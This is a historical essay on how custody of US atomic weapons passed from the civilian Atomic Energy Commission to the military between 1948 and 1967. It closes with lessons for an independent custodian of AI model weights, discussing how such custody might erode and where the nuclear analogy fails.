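That same month General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, formally asked the Commission for all finished weapons. He argued that the services couldn't always be ready to use the bombs unless they had "actual custody" of them. The navy supported him, but General Eisenhower, then army chief of staff, preferred to avoid a confrontation.

The request gained force after a communist coup overthrew the Czechoslovak government in February 1948 and Soviet pressure on Berlin increased in March. The service secretaries and the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, to take the matter to the president. On 11 March Truman told Lilienthal and General Kenneth Nichols, who was replacing Groves, to stop squabbling and work together. Lilienthal thought Truman had stressed civilian control, while Nichols thought Truman had asked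 above all for cooperation, which Nichols took to mean transferring the stockpile.

Forrestal had by then recruited Donald Carpenter, an executive at the Remington Arms Company, as the committee's first civilian chairman. In the last week of May, Carpenter took the commissioners, except Lilienthal, to New Mexico to hear both sides. Nichols presented the military case there and then wrote it up in a memorandum, in which he asked the Commission to join in recommending the transfer.

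Nichols's main argument was unity of command. He held that a single chain of command should run from the president to the unit that fights, and that it should cover weapons as well as men. If two authorities control one function, he argued, confusion alone may leave something essential undone, even when nobody is careless or disloyal. Planners also needed to know the exact location and condition of each weapon.

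Nichols also argued that an atomic device became a reliable weapon only when the men who would use it in battle had taken it apart, repaired it and put it back together. The services had some grounds for complaint. Secrecy rules covered even the bomb's outer casing, so a soldier needed a full FBI investigation before he could look at the casing.

Finally, the military wanted the bombs to be immediately available. It could move its own people anywhere at short notice and store weapons where the war plans called for them. Brereton told the meeting that "prompt and large-scale use" required exclusive military control.

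The word "custody" had by now caused so much trouble that the Military Liaison Committee offered the Commission a definition. On 26 and 27 May 1948 it listed six responsibilities:

1. accounting for weapons and components, both nuclear and non-nuclear
2. protecting them physically in storage
3. inspecting them, both routinely and for operations
4. repairing components where necessary, within the custodian's abilities
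5. making weapons available for training combat personnel
6. making weapons available to scientists, who would study them to improve their design, storage or use

This definition carefully lists a caretaker's duties, and it suited the military's case. Nichols could show that soldiers were already doing much of this work at Sandia, and Carpenter thought that promising scientists access would meet the main technical objection. But the definition leaves out the power to refuse. The Commission was valuable as a separate body because a general who wanted a bomb without the president's order would have to ask civilians, who could refuse.

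### The Commission's case

Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, made the technical argument for civilian custody. He considered the stockpiled bombs more like laboratory devices than factory products, because assembling and testing them called for scientists more than technicians. He said the military could train on dummy parts without holding live ones.

His stronger point concerned research. In April and May 1948 the Commission and the armed forces had tested three new devices at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, in a series called Sandstone. The first had a yield of about 37,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 20,000 for the Nagasaki bomb. Bradbury told the visitors in New Mexico that the tests had made virtually every component in the stockpile obsolete. Many bombs would have to return to Sandia for rebuilding, so a transfer to the military would be only temporary. The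 laboratory also learned what to improve from regular inspections of stored weapons, and Bradbury doubted that even the best military staff could do that work.

He denied that military custody would make the bombs available sooner. He thought the speed depended on procedures worked out in advance, and that it made no difference whether soldiers or civilians followed them.

Both sides agreed that scientists needed access to stored weapons, but they disagreed about whether looking after a bomb could be separated from developing it. Separating the two was hard in 1948 because designs were changing so fast, but it was likely to get easier as designs settled and crews learned. Admiral William Parsons, a veteran of the wartime project, had said in February that it was time to stop believing that only an Einstein could assemble an atomic bomb. In June the Commission's own scientific advisers, led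 by Robert Oppenheimer, mostly seemed to think that the military could learn the work in time, and they suggested transferring part of the stockpile as a compromise.

The technical argument could therefore justify delay but not permanent civilian custody, and Lilienthal didn't rely on it. He believed the atomic bomb was unlike other weapons and that a democracy should keep it in civilian hands. Wellerstein finds two further motives in Lilienthal's journals. Lilienthal thought the military was far too eager to use the bomb, and he wanted to establish the young Commission's independence before habits formed that would undermine it.

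The obvious reply was that the armed forces were already under civilian control. The president is a civilian, and the National Security Act of 1947 required the secretary of defense to be a civilian who had not been on active duty as an officer in the previous ten years, so moving the bombs from Lilienthal to Forrestal would only have moved them from one civilian to another. This is a good reply to the constitutional slogan about civilian control, but it doesn't address the worry about having the same organisation hold the bombs, plan their use and press for permission to use them.

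Lilienthal's position was also stronger than either side quite acknowledged, because the government had no settled policy on who would order an atomic attack. It would have been rash to hand over the stockpile before settling that question. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, pointed out the gap in a memorandum of May 1948. He suggested that the Joint Chiefs might order an attack themselves, or that the decision might be reserved to the president or some other official (Wellerstein 2025).

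### Truman's refusal

The Commission refused to join Nichols's recommendation on 18 June. Six days later Soviet forces cut the last ground link between West Berlin and the western zones of Germany. Forrestal and Lilienthal agreed that each would put his own case to the president, and they met him on 21 July 1948.

Forrestal requested custody of the entire stockpile, with the unanimous support of the Joint Chiefs and the three service secretaries. He warned that divided control carried an "unreasonable risk of mistake, confusion, and failure to act" in a surprise attack. He repeated the arguments about familiarity and placing weapons where they could be used promptly, and claimed that military experience with the bombs would improve their design.

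The meeting went badly for him. Carpenter read the request aloud until the president grew impatient. Lilienthal's notes, published by the National Security Archive (1948), record that he left the technical points for Truman to study later and talked about policy. He also read out the release clause and told Truman that the Commission could transfer the weapons effectively if the president ever declared that an emergency required it. The clause made civilian custody fragile, but it also let Lilienthal argue that the arrangement was safe, because Truman would lose nothing by keeping it.

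Symington, the secretary of the air force, compared the bomb to goods that improve when salesmen report customers' complaints. Royall said that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy went on weapons, and that this made no sense if the country wasn't going to use them. By Lilienthal's account, Truman replied to Symington that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Lilienthal opposed Symington and Royall and was delighted by the exchange, so his notes are not impartial. But Forrestal's drier diary entry, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), matches them on the essential point, recording Truman as saying that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it.

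Truman had probably made up his mind beforehand. Clark Clifford, one of his advisers, had told Lilienthal three weeks earlier that the president was determined to keep custody civilian. Truman informed his cabinet on 23 July and announced the decision the next day, before Forrestal had received a formal reply. In his public statement, which the Truman Library (1948) reproduces, he treated custody as one of "the proper functions of the civil authorities", on the principle that a free society places civil authority above military power.

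Truman's formal letter, which reached Forrestal on 6 August, cited public policy, the close relation between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the general world situation. Only the first of these reasons was likely to last, because research might come to depend less on custody, the military might learn to do the work as efficiently, and the world situation could change within weeks. Truman also told Forrestal that he might reconsider the question after the autumn elections, which suggests that politics influenced the timing.

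In September he gave tacit approval to NSC-30, a policy paper that reserved the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. That filled the gap Royall had pointed out. It also weakened the case for civilian custody, because the military could argue that a separate custodian was no longer needed to protect the president's authority.

### Planning to hand the bombs over

The Commission had always accepted that it would deliver the weapons in a war, but it was less clear how quickly it could do so. In April 1948, with Berlin in danger, Wilson flew to Sandia to check the emergency procedures with Tyler, Bradbury and Montague. He came back convinced that there would be "absolutely no delay". In June, Lilienthal told Forrestal that a message from the president would reach Sandia within thirty minutes. Royall, who was at the meeting, seemed never to have heard of these procedures.

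Without an order from the president, the bombs stayed with the Commission. This protected the country against a commander eager to use them, but an enemy who cut off the president, or killed him before he could act, might have kept the bombs in storage. Forrestal described this danger as a failure to act.

Distance and a shortage of trained people delayed the use of the weapons much more than civilian custody did. Thirty minutes was a small part of the time needed to drop a bomb. Trained teams still had to assemble it, and there were very few of them. Before the Sandstone tests, Strauss warned that if every assembly team went to the Pacific, one surprise attack there could destroy the country's ability to assemble its weapons. Aircraft then had to carry the bombs to bases within range of the Soviet Union. In September 1948 officers told Truman that building storage for atomic bombs in Britain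 would save ten days.

This should have helped Lilienthal, but it pointed to a weakness in his position. The way to save ten days was to store bombs abroad, and in June he had conceded to Forrestal that the Commission couldn't keep custody of weapons at overseas military bases. Five days after that conversation, Truman ordered B-29 bombers to Britain and Germany. The bombs stayed in the United States, but under Lilienthal's concession the Commission would lose custody of them if a president ever decided to store them near the bombers.

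After the refusal, the Defense Department, with the Commission's help, rehearsed and revised the plans to make a transfer as fast as possible. The three service chiefs ordered the special weapons project to train enough people to take over full custody "if and when" the president allowed it. The Commission had promised to speed up the training of military teams, because a quick emergency transfer would be useless if nobody in the military could assemble a bomb. Each improvement in the emergency plan therefore weakened the Commission's technical argument for keeping the weapons in peacetime.

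### Who looked after the weapons

By 1950 the special weapons project had about 1,500 trained people. Under the project's May 1949 agreement with the Commission, they did most of the daily work at the storage sites. They accepted new weapons and components into the stockpile, inspected and maintained them, converted some to newer designs and retired old ones. The Commission supervised their work and still owned the weapons.

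The Defense Department's history gives the staffing of one permanent storage site, known as Site Baker:

| Staff at Site Baker | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| AEC employees | 11 |
| Military assembly teams (two of 77) | 154 |
| Other military technical and administrative staff | 140 to 150 |
| Military security staff | 200 |

The AEC's employees made up about 2 per cent of the people at the site. Soldiers were already protecting, inspecting and repairing the weapons and using them for training, which was custody by the definition the military had proposed in May 1948. The Commission had legal title, the duty of supervision and the laboratories that studied the weapons.

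Eleven civilians couldn't have stopped 200 armed guards from taking the bombs, so the arrangement depended on the guards obeying the law, as Groves had pointed out in 1947. Still, an officer who wanted a weapon without the president's order would have had to override officials from another organisation, who could be expected to report him. That would probably have deterred a commander who was impatient or had misunderstood his orders, but it would have done much less against a determined conspiracy.

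The military's share of the work also weakened one argument for civilian custody. In 1948 Bradbury could say that soldiers lacked the skill to look after the bombs, but by 1950 they were looking after both the nuclear and the non-nuclear parts at every storage site. The Commission had neither enough staff nor a plan to run the sites without them.

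## The transfer of atomic weapons to the military, 1950 to 1967

In the spring of 1950 the Commission still had custody of every American atomic weapon, although soldiers did most of the work of looking after them. By the spring of 1967 it had custody of no finished weapons. Four presidents made this change without a vote in Congress, through a series of orders under the clause that let a president release weapons to the armed forces. Congress kept that clause almost unchanged when it rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954.

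The fullest account is the Department of Defense's official history. Wellerstein (2018), in *OASOD, "History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons"*, describes the released copy as heavily redacted. Censors removed many quantities and host country names, so it is often easier to date a transfer than to say how many weapons moved.

### Bombs without their cores

An atomic bomb of 1950 came in two parts, a capsule of fissile material (the nuclear component) and everything else (the non-nuclear assembly). The assembly could not produce a nuclear explosion without the capsule, so a president could give the military most of a bomb without giving it a working weapon.

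On 14 June 1950 Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 assemblies of the Mark 4 bomb for training. The head of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project had asked for them, arguing that his teams had to assemble bombs for several days at a stretch, using bombs in the same condition as those in the stockpile, to prove they could work as fast as the war plans required. Air force and navy crews needed practice too.

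After the Korean War began on 25 June, the Joint Chiefs asked to store assemblies in Britain. The United States was sending more bombers overseas. With the assemblies already in Britain, only the capsules would have to cross the Atlantic, so the first strikes could come sooner and the plan would need fewer transport aircraft, which the war had made scarce. Robert LeBaron, who now chaired the Military Liaison Committee, persuaded the commissioners to support the request. The next day Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, and Gordon Dean, the Commission's new chairman, took it to Truman, who approved it. Twenty days later he approved sending more assemblies to Guam and to an aircraft carrier.

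The official historians date LeBaron's meeting to 10 June, which can't be right if the request was a response to the war. Dean also didn't become chairman until July. If the meeting was on 10 July, Truman's approvals came on 11 July and at the end of that month, which fits the history's chronology, where these transfers appear under August. The chronology misdates an order about another carrier to December 1951. The main text dates it to December 1950, and the surrounding entries in the chronology support the earlier date.

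In September a carrier sailed for the Mediterranean with eleven assemblies on board. The Commission kept the capsules in the United States, ready to go by air if the president ordered it.

The Commission had hardly resisted. Lilienthal had left in February, and even before the Korean War the Commission's staff were considering a proposal to give the military custody of all the non-nuclear parts in the stockpile and responsibility for routine maintenance of the capsules.

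### Complete weapons on Guam

In the spring of 1951 the Joint Chiefs asked Truman for a small number of complete weapons. The commissioners had assumed that their chairman, Dean, would be able to give the president his views on any such request, along with the secretaries of state and defense. Dean learned of this request, though the official historians couldn't determine how, and telephoned the White House. Truman invited him over on the afternoon of 6 April, but by then he had already decided to approve it. Dean came away with the impression that Truman would at least consult the Commission and the State Department before using the weapons.

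The stated reason for the order was national defence. Truman made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, his personal representative for custody of the weapons, and an air force unit received them on Guam in late June. Truman released no other nuclear components for operational use during his presidency.

At least one commissioner already thought that the Commission's custody was "an empty concept". At about the same time, the Commission and the Military Liaison Committee jointly proposed giving the military enough capsules to match all the assemblies already overseas. The Joint Chiefs rejected the proposal as "untimely".

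### Dividing custody by place

The Joint Chiefs raised the general question of custody again in December 1951, complaining that divided responsibility for the stockpile was harmful. The next month they set a minimum number of weapons that the country could not reach for years. The Defense Department concluded that, until the country reached that minimum, it should have custody of every weapon except those the Commission needed to inspect. In a study later in 1952, the department argued that the stockpile would soon be so large that storing it would be "big business" and would need clear lines of responsibility. Since the department used both the current shortage and the expected growth to argue for custody, the number of weapons was probably not its real reason.

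On 10 September 1952 Truman approved principles for the custody and use of atomic weapons. The president would authorise any use, through the secretary of defense. The Defense Department would have custody of all weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" required. The Commission would keep the rest, and its staff could inspect weapons in military hands.

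The rule for weapons abroad was clear, but the rule for weapons at home set no numerical limit. It depended on what the armed forces needed to be ready, and they were bound to be the main judges of that. They could therefore ask for more and more of the stockpile without any change to the principles. Later that year the Defense Department prepared to ask for custody of the whole stockpile at once, but dropped the idea as inadvisable after consulting the secretary of state and the Commission's chairman.

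Truman was more cautious about particular requests. In 1952 the Joint Chiefs also wanted to store assemblies in several more countries. He was willing to send reasonable numbers to ships and to places firmly under American control, but elsewhere he wanted a stable host country and enough American troops to protect the weapons. He added that the amounts he had already approved should be enough if the services could fly components to where they needed them as quickly as they claimed. The Joint Chiefs replied that enemy action and poor communications would delay deliveries in a war, and that the bombs would be at no greater risk than the American soldiers already there.

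Eisenhower was more willing to agree. On 20 June 1953, at the request of his secretary of defense and with the support of the State Department and the Commission's chairman, he approved sending capsules to places where the United States could decide alone, namely Guam and aircraft carriers. The number of capsules at each place could not exceed the number of assemblies. The military could now turn about half the assemblies in its custody into working weapons without a delivery from the Commission. By June 1954 it also had permission to keep complete weapons in Britain and West Germany.

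In September 1954 the Joint Chiefs asked to store weapons at operational bases inside the United States, including 22 sites for strategic bombers. On 1 December Eisenhower approved dispersal, at home and abroad, as far as military readiness required. The plan would raise the share of nuclear components stationed with the forces from about 19 per cent that month to about 40 per cent by July 1955. Eisenhower wrote that he would order each transfer separately, but Charles Wilson, his secretary of defense, told the Joint Chiefs that they would need further approval only for additional components under later schedules. The official historians noted this discrepancy but found no sign that anyone had objected.

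From then on, transfers followed a routine. The Joint Chiefs proposed numbers for the coming year, civilian officials commented, and the president signed. These decisions were seldom about custody itself.

### The 600-kiloton limit

In June 1955 the Joint Chiefs asked to disperse about three quarters of the stockpile, including thermonuclear weapons, by mid-1956. Commanders planned to use most of their weapons in the first few days of a war, when resupply would be difficult, and scattered weapons would be harder for an enemy to destroy. Eisenhower approved the general plan on 29 August, but he left the Commission with custody of any weapon with a yield above 600 kilotons, about thirty times that of the Nagasaki bomb, even when the weapon was at a military base or on a ship.

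The Commission maintained civilian custody on military bases by posting a small detachment at each one. The detachment kept the capsules in its own locked structures. Nobody could insert a capsule into a large bomb unless the Commission's custodian approved and was present. But the Commission depended mostly on military communications to reach its custodians.

By February 1956 the Joint Chiefs were complaining about the arrangement. With the large bombs of that time, crews had to install the capsule before they loaded the bomb into an aircraft. If they loaded bombs early as a precaution, they had to unload them again when the president released the capsules. If a bomber fled a threatened base with an incomplete bomb, it had to land again before it could attack. A Commission employee aboard a ship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. Wilson wrote to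 Lewis Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, that the arrangement served "no real purpose". He understood that the Commission felt strongly about keeping it, so he asked only for easier terms.

The Commission gave way in stages. In June 1956 it agreed to withdraw its civilians from ships, aircraft and vehicles, and from February 1957 it used military representatives wherever large weapons were dispersed. The commanding officer of a bomber base or warship now held these weapons on the Commission's behalf and answered to it for their custody, but he was also the person a separate custodian would have had to refuse. Wellerstein dates the transfer of some high-yield weapons to the military to 1956, but in the official account they stayed in the Commission's legal custody until 1959.

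Officials also loosened the rules for emergencies. A practice alert in June 1955 had shown that transferring the Commission's remaining weapons could take dangerously long. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved a procedure under which all the Commission's finished weapons would pass to the military automatically once one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency. The president did not have to approve the transfer at the time. A revision in March 1960 tightened this slightly by requiring an order from the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority that included a code word known to the Commission's custodians.

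In September 1958 the Joint Chiefs again asked for custody of every dispersed weapon, and this time the Commission agreed. Eisenhower approved the change on 3 January 1959. He gave the final order on 26 February, after the Commission had informed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress. The Commission kept custody only of reserve weapons at storage sites.

### Twelve thousand weapons

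The official history includes a table of custody at the end of each fiscal year, then 30 June. Censors removed the figures for each side from the released copy, leaving only the totals, so the last column below is a description based on the orders.

| 30 June | Total weapons | What the armed forces had in their custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 169 | Nothing, apart from short loans for training |
| 1950 | 298 (probably) | 90 assemblies for training, without capsules |
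| 1951 | 438 | A small number of complete weapons, and assemblies overseas |
| 1952 | 832 | The same kinds of holding |
| 1953 | 1,161 | Capsules newly approved for about half their assemblies |
| 1954 | 1,630 | Complete weapons also approved for Britain and West Germany |
| 1955 | 2,280 | Weapons also approved for bases in the United States |
| 1956 | 3,620 | Dispersed weapons of up to 600 kilotons |
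| 1957 | 5,828 | The same, with officers holding larger ones for the Commission |
| 1958 | 7,402 | The same |
| 1959 | 12,305 | All dispersed weapons, about 82 per cent of the stockpile |

The scanned figure for 1950 looks like 198, but 298 is more likely, since the government has published a total of 299 for that year.

Wellerstein's figures for the start and end of Eisenhower's presidency fit this table well. In 1953 the Commission held all but a few dozen of around 1,000 weapons. In 1961 there were some 18,000 weapons, and the military controlled 90 per cent of them.

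When Eisenhower left office, the Commission held 10 per cent of the 18,000 weapons in the stockpile, or 1,800, which was more than it had held when he arrived. The military's holding had meanwhile grown from a few dozen to about 16,000, mostly because it was given the weapons that the factories were adding each year. To keep even half the stockpile in 1961, the Commission would have needed custody of 9,000 weapons, many of them at bases and on ships, where it had already found custody hard to exercise.

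### American weapons at allied bases

While the Commission was giving up the large weapons, the United States was preparing to put some of its warheads on allied aircraft and missiles. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, NATO's leaders agreed to stockpile American warheads in Europe for the allies to use in a war. American law barred foreign governments from possessing the weapons, so American units would keep custody of the warheads until the president released them.

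Officials defined custody as enough control that a person would need "an act of force" to get a weapon, or secret information about it, without permission. They did not specify how much force. For slower weapons, such as short-range missiles, the American custodian kept an essential part until the order came. The part was either the capsule or, in newer designs, an arming plug without which the warhead could not detonate. For the Nike Hercules air-defence missile, custodians kept the plug and the parts that ignited the rocket, and controlled the firing console.

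Some longer-range missiles had their warheads attached all the time, because fitting a part just before launch would have taken too long. A launch needed two keys, one held by an American officer and the other by an officer from the host country. By early 1960 some allied squadrons also kept two aircraft each on fifteen-minute alert, loaded with American bombs.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became the main check on these arrangements. Since 1954 the Defense Department, like the Commission, had been required to keep it informed. Formal agreements with allies had to be submitted to the committee at least thirty days before they took effect. In 1958 Congress extended the wait to sixty days and gave itself the power to reject an agreement.

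At hearings in early 1960, committee members accepted the general definition of custody but disagreed about allied planes loaded with American bombs. Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman, thought that these bombs were already in joint custody, so Congress would have to change the law to permit the arrangement. Representative Chet Holifield thought that the United States kept custody until the plane took off. The State and Defense Departments said that the arrangements were legal and that the president could let the planes take off if an attack was imminent.

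Holifield then led a subcommittee on a tour of the European bases. Its report, finished in December 1960, concluded that the two departments had not complied with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. It found "serious doubt" that American custodians had the legally required possession of weapons on alert aircraft and missiles. In 1958 the Defense Department had assured Congress that nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft or missile. But in January 1960 NATO's supreme commander decided to put complete weapons on allied aircraft, and the procedures were in effect by July, before the Defense Department told the committee. The department had also made arrangements with one ally, whose name the censors removed, without either of the usual agreements and without telling the committee.

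The committee was defending its own powers, and the executive branch could reasonably argue that it had stayed within the law. But the committee's complaint about secrecy is hard to rebut, because the committee had to find out for itself that the conditions of custody had changed. The subcommittee said that if the government wanted to share possession with allies, it should openly ask Congress to change the law. It also recommended a coded lock on every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

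### Locks on the weapons

The lock is called a permissive action link. It blocks a weapon's arming system until someone enters the right code, so an officer can have physical possession of a bomb and be unable to set it off. Keeping capsules in the United States had achieved something similar, but a capsule had to be flown across an ocean, and a code can be sent by radio. The weapon can therefore stay loaded on an aircraft while someone far away controls its use.

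Kennedy took up the idea, and on 10 April 1962 he approved more weapons for allied forces and ordered the Commission to develop and produce the locks as soon as practicable. By then the Commission no longer had custody of most weapons, but its engineers could build a restraint into them. In June 1965 Johnson directed that the locks also go on weapons meant for American forces in continental Europe, with priority for those on alert. The locks therefore protected against unauthorised use by American officers as well as by allies.

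The official historians wrote that the Defense Department had won its battle for custody but was soon to "lose the war for control". This overstates the loss a little, because the department still held the weapons and the locks did not reduce their number. The number of tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe rose by about 60 per cent between 1961 and the end of 1963, and in September 1966 the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, said that there were almost 7,000 warheads there. A lock also doesn't stop someone from carrying a weapon away or taking it apart to study it, so the weapons still needed guards. Somebody also had to keep the codes, and the protection depended on the rules for releasing them.

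### The last 1,800 weapons

The Commission tried once more to slow the transfers. On 16 January 1961, four days before he left office, Eisenhower signed his last dispersal order. On 7 February the Commission's acting chairman told Kennedy that the Commission would delay carrying out the order so that he could review it. The Commission was worried about sending more weapons to Western Europe, and it thought moving weapons from its own storage to sites beside military bases was eroding civilian control. The Joint Chiefs protested, and the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatrick, denied that civilian control was eroding.

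In May Kennedy approved the plan for American forces only, adding that it was desirable to keep a "substantial reserve" at the national storage sites. The Commission released a first batch of weapons and held back the rest until someone explained the phrase. The matter was settled soon after Gilpatrick wrote to the White House on 22 June. The official history records no other case in which the Commission withheld weapons that a president had ordered it to transfer. In this case it did so by appealing to his successor. The delay had little effect on supply, partly because production was already late. In the first eight and a half months of the fiscal year, the factories had made only 49 per cent of the weapons due for the whole year.

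By 1966 the approved plans left the Commission with about 1,800 weapons, or 6 per cent of the stockpile, at eight military sites in the United States. Keeping custody of them took 36 staff positions and cost $293,000 a year, about $163 per weapon. On 11 July the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing them over to the Defense Department, saying that custody of so few weapons no longer served a practical purpose. Officials then spent months arguing about how to describe the Commission's remaining duties. President Johnson ordered the transfer on 10 February 1967, and the Commission and the Defense Department signed a new agreement in March. The Commission continued to make weapons and check their quality.

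The president kept the authority to use the weapons throughout these years, as set out in Truman's principles of 1952, which also gave the military custody abroad. From 1956 Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, such as the air defence of the United States. Presidents also controlled where the weapons went. Eisenhower personally signed each dispersal order, with the quantities listed on a separate sheet for secrecy. Kennedy rejected the dispersal plan for fiscal year 1962, and Johnson capped the number of weapons in Europe.

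### Three causes and the order of events

Wellerstein stresses that civilian custody ended gradually, not through a single decision. He gives three connected reasons: the Cold War made the ability to use the bomb quickly seem more important, the Commission became less determined to keep the weapons, and new designs made it harder to store a bomb in two parts.

The danger of war best explains why the transfers began. The assemblies went to Britain because of the Korean War, and complete weapons went to Guam while the fighting continued. But Truman had refused a transfer during the Berlin crisis of 1948, so a crisis was not enough by itself. By 1950 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and American soldiers had learned to look after the weapons. The largest transfers came after the Korean War ended, when the pressure came from fear of a surprise attack and from war plans that used most of the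 weapons in the first few days. The armed forces wrote those plans, so they had partly created the requirement themselves. The last transfer, in 1967, had more to do with the cost of keeping a separate staff.

The Commission repeatedly showed that it was losing interest in custody. Its staff considered giving up the non-nuclear parts in 1950, it offered the Joint Chiefs more capsules than they wanted in 1951, and Seaborg proposed the final transfer himself. But its interest did not decline steadily, since it kept legal custody of the largest weapons from August 1955 until February 1959 and resisted again in 1961. A more determined chairman might have changed little anyway. Lilienthal won in 1948 because Truman agreed with him, and in 1951 Truman had made up his mind before Dean arrived.

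Weapon design seems to have mattered later than the other two causes. In 1953 and 1954, when Eisenhower allowed the military to hold capsules and assemblies together, many bombs still had removable capsules. Some were designed to let the crew insert the capsule in flight, which made separate storage more practical. By 1959 the dispersal plans included weapons with sealed pits, whose fissile material was built in permanently and couldn't be stored separately, but presidents had already stopped insisting on separate custody for most other weapons.

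Wellerstein himself warns against overstating the role of technology. He argues that if civilian custody had been the main concern, the designs could have reflected it. Under the principles of 1952, the Defense Department specified the military characteristics of new weapons, so the department that wanted custody had a large say in whether a bomb would have a removable part. A president who wanted to keep the weapons divided could have required one.

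The weapons in Europe are evidence for his view. Custodians could keep the arming plug of a sealed-pit warhead, which gave them about as much control over the weapon as keeping a capsule would have. A civilian could have kept the plug as easily as a soldier. But keeping it separately would have delayed use of the weapon, and for some missiles the Defense Department thought that removing a vital part would cause an unacceptable delay and might even make the system less safe. These drawbacks would have been much smaller for a bomb in a storage bunker.

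## What the atomic precedent implies for a custodian of weights

The Commission lost custody of atomic weapons through lawful presidential orders and its own working habits, even though nobody repealed civilian custody. A custodian of model weights could lose custody in similar ways. One case can't show how likely that is, but it suggests where to look for weak points. Some of these would apply to weights almost unchanged, while others depended on features of bombs that files don't share.

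### How a custodian could lose the weights

Truman intended to keep the weapons in civilian hands. Wainstein's declassified study, *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, quotes him telling an adviser in June 1948 that he would oppose any change as long as he was in the White House. On 6 April 1949 he told the Commission's scientific advisers that the question was settled and that he had no reason to think he would change his mind. Exactly two years later he released nine complete bombs. He probably meant what he said in 1949, but the release clause let him change his mind without anyone's consent. A public custodian of weights would have the same weakness if its statute let one official order a release whenever national defence required it. The comparison fits a private custodian less well, because changing its contract would probably take two people, the lab's chief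 executive and the custodian's director, though one of them might be paying the other.

The Commission also depended on the armed forces to do its work. In March 1951 its chairman told the Military Liaison Committee that civilian custody was an empty idea because the military already did so much of the job. The exact equivalent for weights is a vault run by the lab's own engineers. Few people know how to run a frontier model on thousands of chips, and Marlow's engineers would have written much of the software, so the custodian would be tempted to borrow them. Within a year they might be restarting the machines, finding the faults and explaining code changes to the reviewers who approve them. The problem could be worse than the Commission's, because the soldiers and the Commission answered to the same president, while Marlow's engineers would answer to the chief executive whom the custodian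 is supposed to restrain.

Wainstein considers the removable capsule the key to how the custody dispute ended, because it let officials settle the question one piece at a time. By the end of July 1950 there were 89 sets of non-nuclear parts in Britain, and each transfer up to then had a sensible reason, such as training or a shortage of transport aircraft. The 1955 agreement on large weapons let base crews take parts other than capsules for exercises, fly them in tactical aircraft and load them into bombers if a commander judged that there was an emergency. It specified that none of this counted as a transfer of custody. Representative Chet Holifield told the House in February 1960 that civilian control had eroded partly through "a gradual step-by-step surrender" to military pressure, and partly because the weapons had multiplied in type and number.

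Marlow might ask first for a small distilled version that runs on phones, then for a fine-tuned version for a hospital group that can't send records outside its own network, and later for an old model for its researchers to take apart. Refusing any of these requests would look petty. The comparison with the early atomic transfers is loose, because those gave the military most of a weapon but not the capsule, without which it couldn't produce a nuclear explosion. Each of these versions would be a working model that Marlow's chief executive could start misusing the day it was released, even if it was weaker than the newest model.

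A crisis makes it easier to blame the custodian for delays that have other causes. In 1948 General George Kenney, who commanded the air force's strategic bombers, wanted the air force to control the stockpile. He also reported that a single bomb carrier would need up to five days to take off and a full group up to thirty days to attack. Custody accounted for very little of that. The Korean War still led to the first large transfers to the military, and the exceptional measures outlasted the emergency. Five weeks before the armistice of July 1953, Eisenhower let the armed forces have capsules to match their assemblies on Guam and aircraft carriers. For weights, the crisis might be a wave of attacks on hospital computers or news that a rival state had a better model. The political pressure would be much the same, but the practical case for a transfer is only loosely similar, because Marlow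 could use the model throughout the crisis without possessing it.

Sealed-pit bombs made it impractical to store the fissile material separately. A model that kept learning while it worked would create a similar problem for a custodian, whose copy would be out of date within hours. This is speculative, since labs still mostly release fixed versions. A nearer prospect is a drone that carries its model on board so it can keep flying when it loses its radio link, and phones already run small models without a connection. The Defense Department could ask for bomb designs that suited it, and a lab would have even more freedom because it designs its own models.

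The Commission also stopped insisting on full custody. According to Wainstein, it offered to hand over the non-nuclear parts of the whole stockpile in March 1950, three months before the Korean War. This precedent applies directly to weights because it concerns how officials behave when they do the same job for years. If Marlow submitted 200 fine-tuning jobs a week, the custodian's reviewers would see more than 10,000 a year, nearly all of them harmless. After two years without a refusal, nobody could tell from the records whether Marlow had behaved well or the reviewers had stopped reading the jobs. An outside auditor could find out by submitting disguised harmful jobs and counting how many the reviewers caught.

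The Commission's chairman learned of the decisive transfer in 1951, too late to argue. A custodian could be in the same position if a government wants the weights, as the 90-minute order about Fable 5 suggests. The comparison is looser if the lab wants them, because Marlow can't take weights from the vault before asking. But it can sign a contract to install the model in a foreign ministry by March, announce the deal, and then ask. The custodian could still refuse, but it would be blamed for a broken contract and a diplomatic embarrassment.

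### Differences between warheads and weights

Most published criticism of the nuclear analogy concerns whether an international body could stop AI from spreading, as the International Atomic Energy Agency tries to do with nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons to doubt that one could. AI has uses throughout the economy. It has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few countries can keep from the rest. Its value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that no technical line separates peaceful AI from dangerous AI. A country can run reactors and agree not to enrich uranium to bomb grade, but a model that helps chemists design medicines may also help a terrorist make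 neurotoxins.

These objections are much more damaging to a plan for locking up every capable model than to one for guarding the few best. A custodian can restrain Marlow's chief executive without stopping anyone else from building models. Still, the point about gradual value matters for custody. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the best were free to download. If that remains true, a model is worth guarding only until the free ones catch up, and the custodian could then stop guarding it. The Commission never had such an end date, because old bombs stay dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make the atomic comparison much closer. They also insist that AI is not a weapon, a claim that has become harder to defend since Anthropic judged Mythos too good at hacking for general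 release.

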